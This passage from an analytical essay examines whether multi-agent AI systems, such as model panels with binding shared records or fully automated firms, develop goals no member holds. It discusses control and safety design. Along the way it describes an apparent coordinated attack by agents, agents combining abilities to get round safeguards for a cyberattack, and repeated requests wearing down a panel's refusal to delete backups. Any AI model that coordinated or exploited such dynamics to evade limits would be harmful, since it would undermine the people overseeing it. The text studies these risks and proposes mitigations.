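It is also unclear who held the goal of the attack. The most prominent coordinator, PHASEONE[big], was not the main agent behind it, but another coordinator may have had that goal and recruited the others. Agents with similar assigned tasks also had reasons of their own to cooperate. An agent that writes that it should obey the collective may not be reporting what caused its behaviour. The case is good evidence that a record can bind agents without anyone designing it to, but weaker evidence that the group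 had a goal that no agent held.

### Services, emergent goals and automated firms

Some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI need not be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind that pursues a utility function, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler looked instead at how developers produce AI systems, which services these systems perform and which human tasks they could automate. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler contrasted such services, some of which may be agents, with a single entity called "The AI".

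One argument for this view is that services tend to be specialised and to focus on the task in hand. Another is that a system made of rational agents need not be a rational agent, since its members may compete with or criticise one another. The theory of judgment aggregation supports the second argument by showing that consistent members don't guarantee a consistent group, but it also shows how to make a group consistent. An engineer can do this by connecting several services with a premise-based rule and a binding record, even if every service remains narrow. Building AI from services therefore doesn't determine whether the whole system has a goal.

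*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a group of models may overcome limits that make its individual members safer, such as a narrow domain or a lack of long-term memory and planning. A shared record, for example, gives the group a memory that its members lack. The report also argues that AI agents may form a higher-level agent more easily than other entities can, because they can readily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour. It acknowledges that discussions of emergence in advanced systems are "necessarily quite speculative", and takes its examples from simpler cases.

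One of these designs is a swarm of termite-inspired robots that can build large structures without central coordination. The goal belongs to the designer, though it could look like the swarm's because no robot needs the overall plan. A person chooses the structure, and software works out the robots' local rules from it. The robots would go on following those rules even if the person no longer wanted the building.

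Genewein and colleagues apply List and Pettit's theory directly to AI, suggesting that human-level AI agents could form group agents, "such as fully automated corporations", whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their members. Developers might design these firms, or the firms might emerge from markets in AI services. Corporations are a natural example, since *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats them as the standard case of a collective that is itself an agent. But a fully automated corporation could use almost any of the designs in the table.

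In one version of an AI firm, an AI chief executive talks directly to every worker. Human firms can't do this because people communicate slowly, so they need many layers of management, and the managers at each layer pass on only part of what they know. Genewein and colleagues expect machines to need fewer layers. The chief executive would be a planner with a very large number of workers, and the firm's goal would be the planner's. If all the workers were copies of one model with the same instructions, they might all hold the goal. Neither firm would have a goal that was irreducible to its members' goals, but that wouldn't make it less dangerous.

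In another version of the firm, committees of models set policies, budgets and contracts that later committees have to respect. This firm is much closer to the panel with a binding record, and could end up with priorities that none of its models would choose. Faster communication may make this version less common, because it makes central control practical at a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues leave open which forms of organisation will arise in which situations. They also describe economies of AI agents that coordinate through auctions and prices and might solve problems in ways no participant understands. The conclusion about markets applies to these economies, however capable they become.

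### Does inconsistency protect us?

Engineers have good reasons to want a binding record. Without one, a system may take a server offline to install a patch after one vote, then abandon the installation after the next. A record also makes a system easier to hold to account. Pettit contrasts a political party with the general public. If opinion polls show that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more of everything else, no one can be accused of inconsistency, because each person's views may be coherent. A party that announced all three would have to explain itself. Similarly, an auditor who asks why a panel is installing a patch can trace the decision to three entries in its record.

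The record that makes the panel reliable and open to inspection also lets it keep following a plan that all its models reject. The designer therefore faces a trade-off, because inconsistency makes a system worse both at its job and at pursuing a goal of its own.

Suppose a panel has an 80 percent chance of approving each step of a ten-step plan, independently of the other steps. If every step needs a new vote, the panel completes the plan about 11 percent of the time. If approving the first step commits the panel to the rest, it completes the plan 80 percent of the time. Voting on each step also lets members stop a plan they no longer support and gives an outside observer more time to notice it.

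Poor coordination can limit groups in a similar way. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. A suitable shared record can ease that limit, at least for a task that divides well and has a reliable grader. Such a record helped Anthropic's agents write a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. These limits are not a dependable safeguard, because developers have a strong incentive to remove them.

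Inconsistency can also make a system less safe, because safety rules are commitments too. Suppose a panel that keeps no record of its decisions refuses to delete the company's backups, but each new vote has a 10 percent chance of approving the deletion. Someone who asks 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one approval. A panel that stored its first refusal and treated it as binding would keep refusing. A group that can't keep to a decision gives more power to whoever keeps asking, which could be one of its own models.

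A group can also do harm without a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues mention two cases, neither of which contradictory majorities would prevent. In one, agents that each act rationally together use up a shared resource. In the other, agents combine harmless abilities to get round safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

Inconsistency therefore makes it harder for a system to persist with a goal of its own, but it also makes it harder for the system to keep to anything else, including its limits. A designer can target the problem more precisely by setting different rules for different entries. For example, prohibitions could stay in force until a person lifts them, while plans could expire after a few days unless a new vote renews them.

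Human organisations have a further safeguard, which is that an official who thinks a policy is wrong can refuse to carry it out. Pettit argues that people decide for themselves whether to act in a group's name, and that members who don't vote on a decision can usually still contest it or leave. A model that receives the instruction "prepare the server" may have no information about the policy behind it, or about the fact that every model on the panel opposed that policy. The software could restore some of this check by storing the votes with each conclusion and showing both to any model that has to act on that conclusion.

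The system could also refer a plan to a person if no model supports it. That rule would have stopped Thursday's installation, but not if even one model had favoured it. A stricter rule would require a majority to support the plan itself. But if the models are consistent, any majority for installing a patch is also a majority for each premise. Under the stricter rule, the system would therefore install exactly the patches that a vote on the conclusion alone would approve, and the premise votes would no longer affect what it does.
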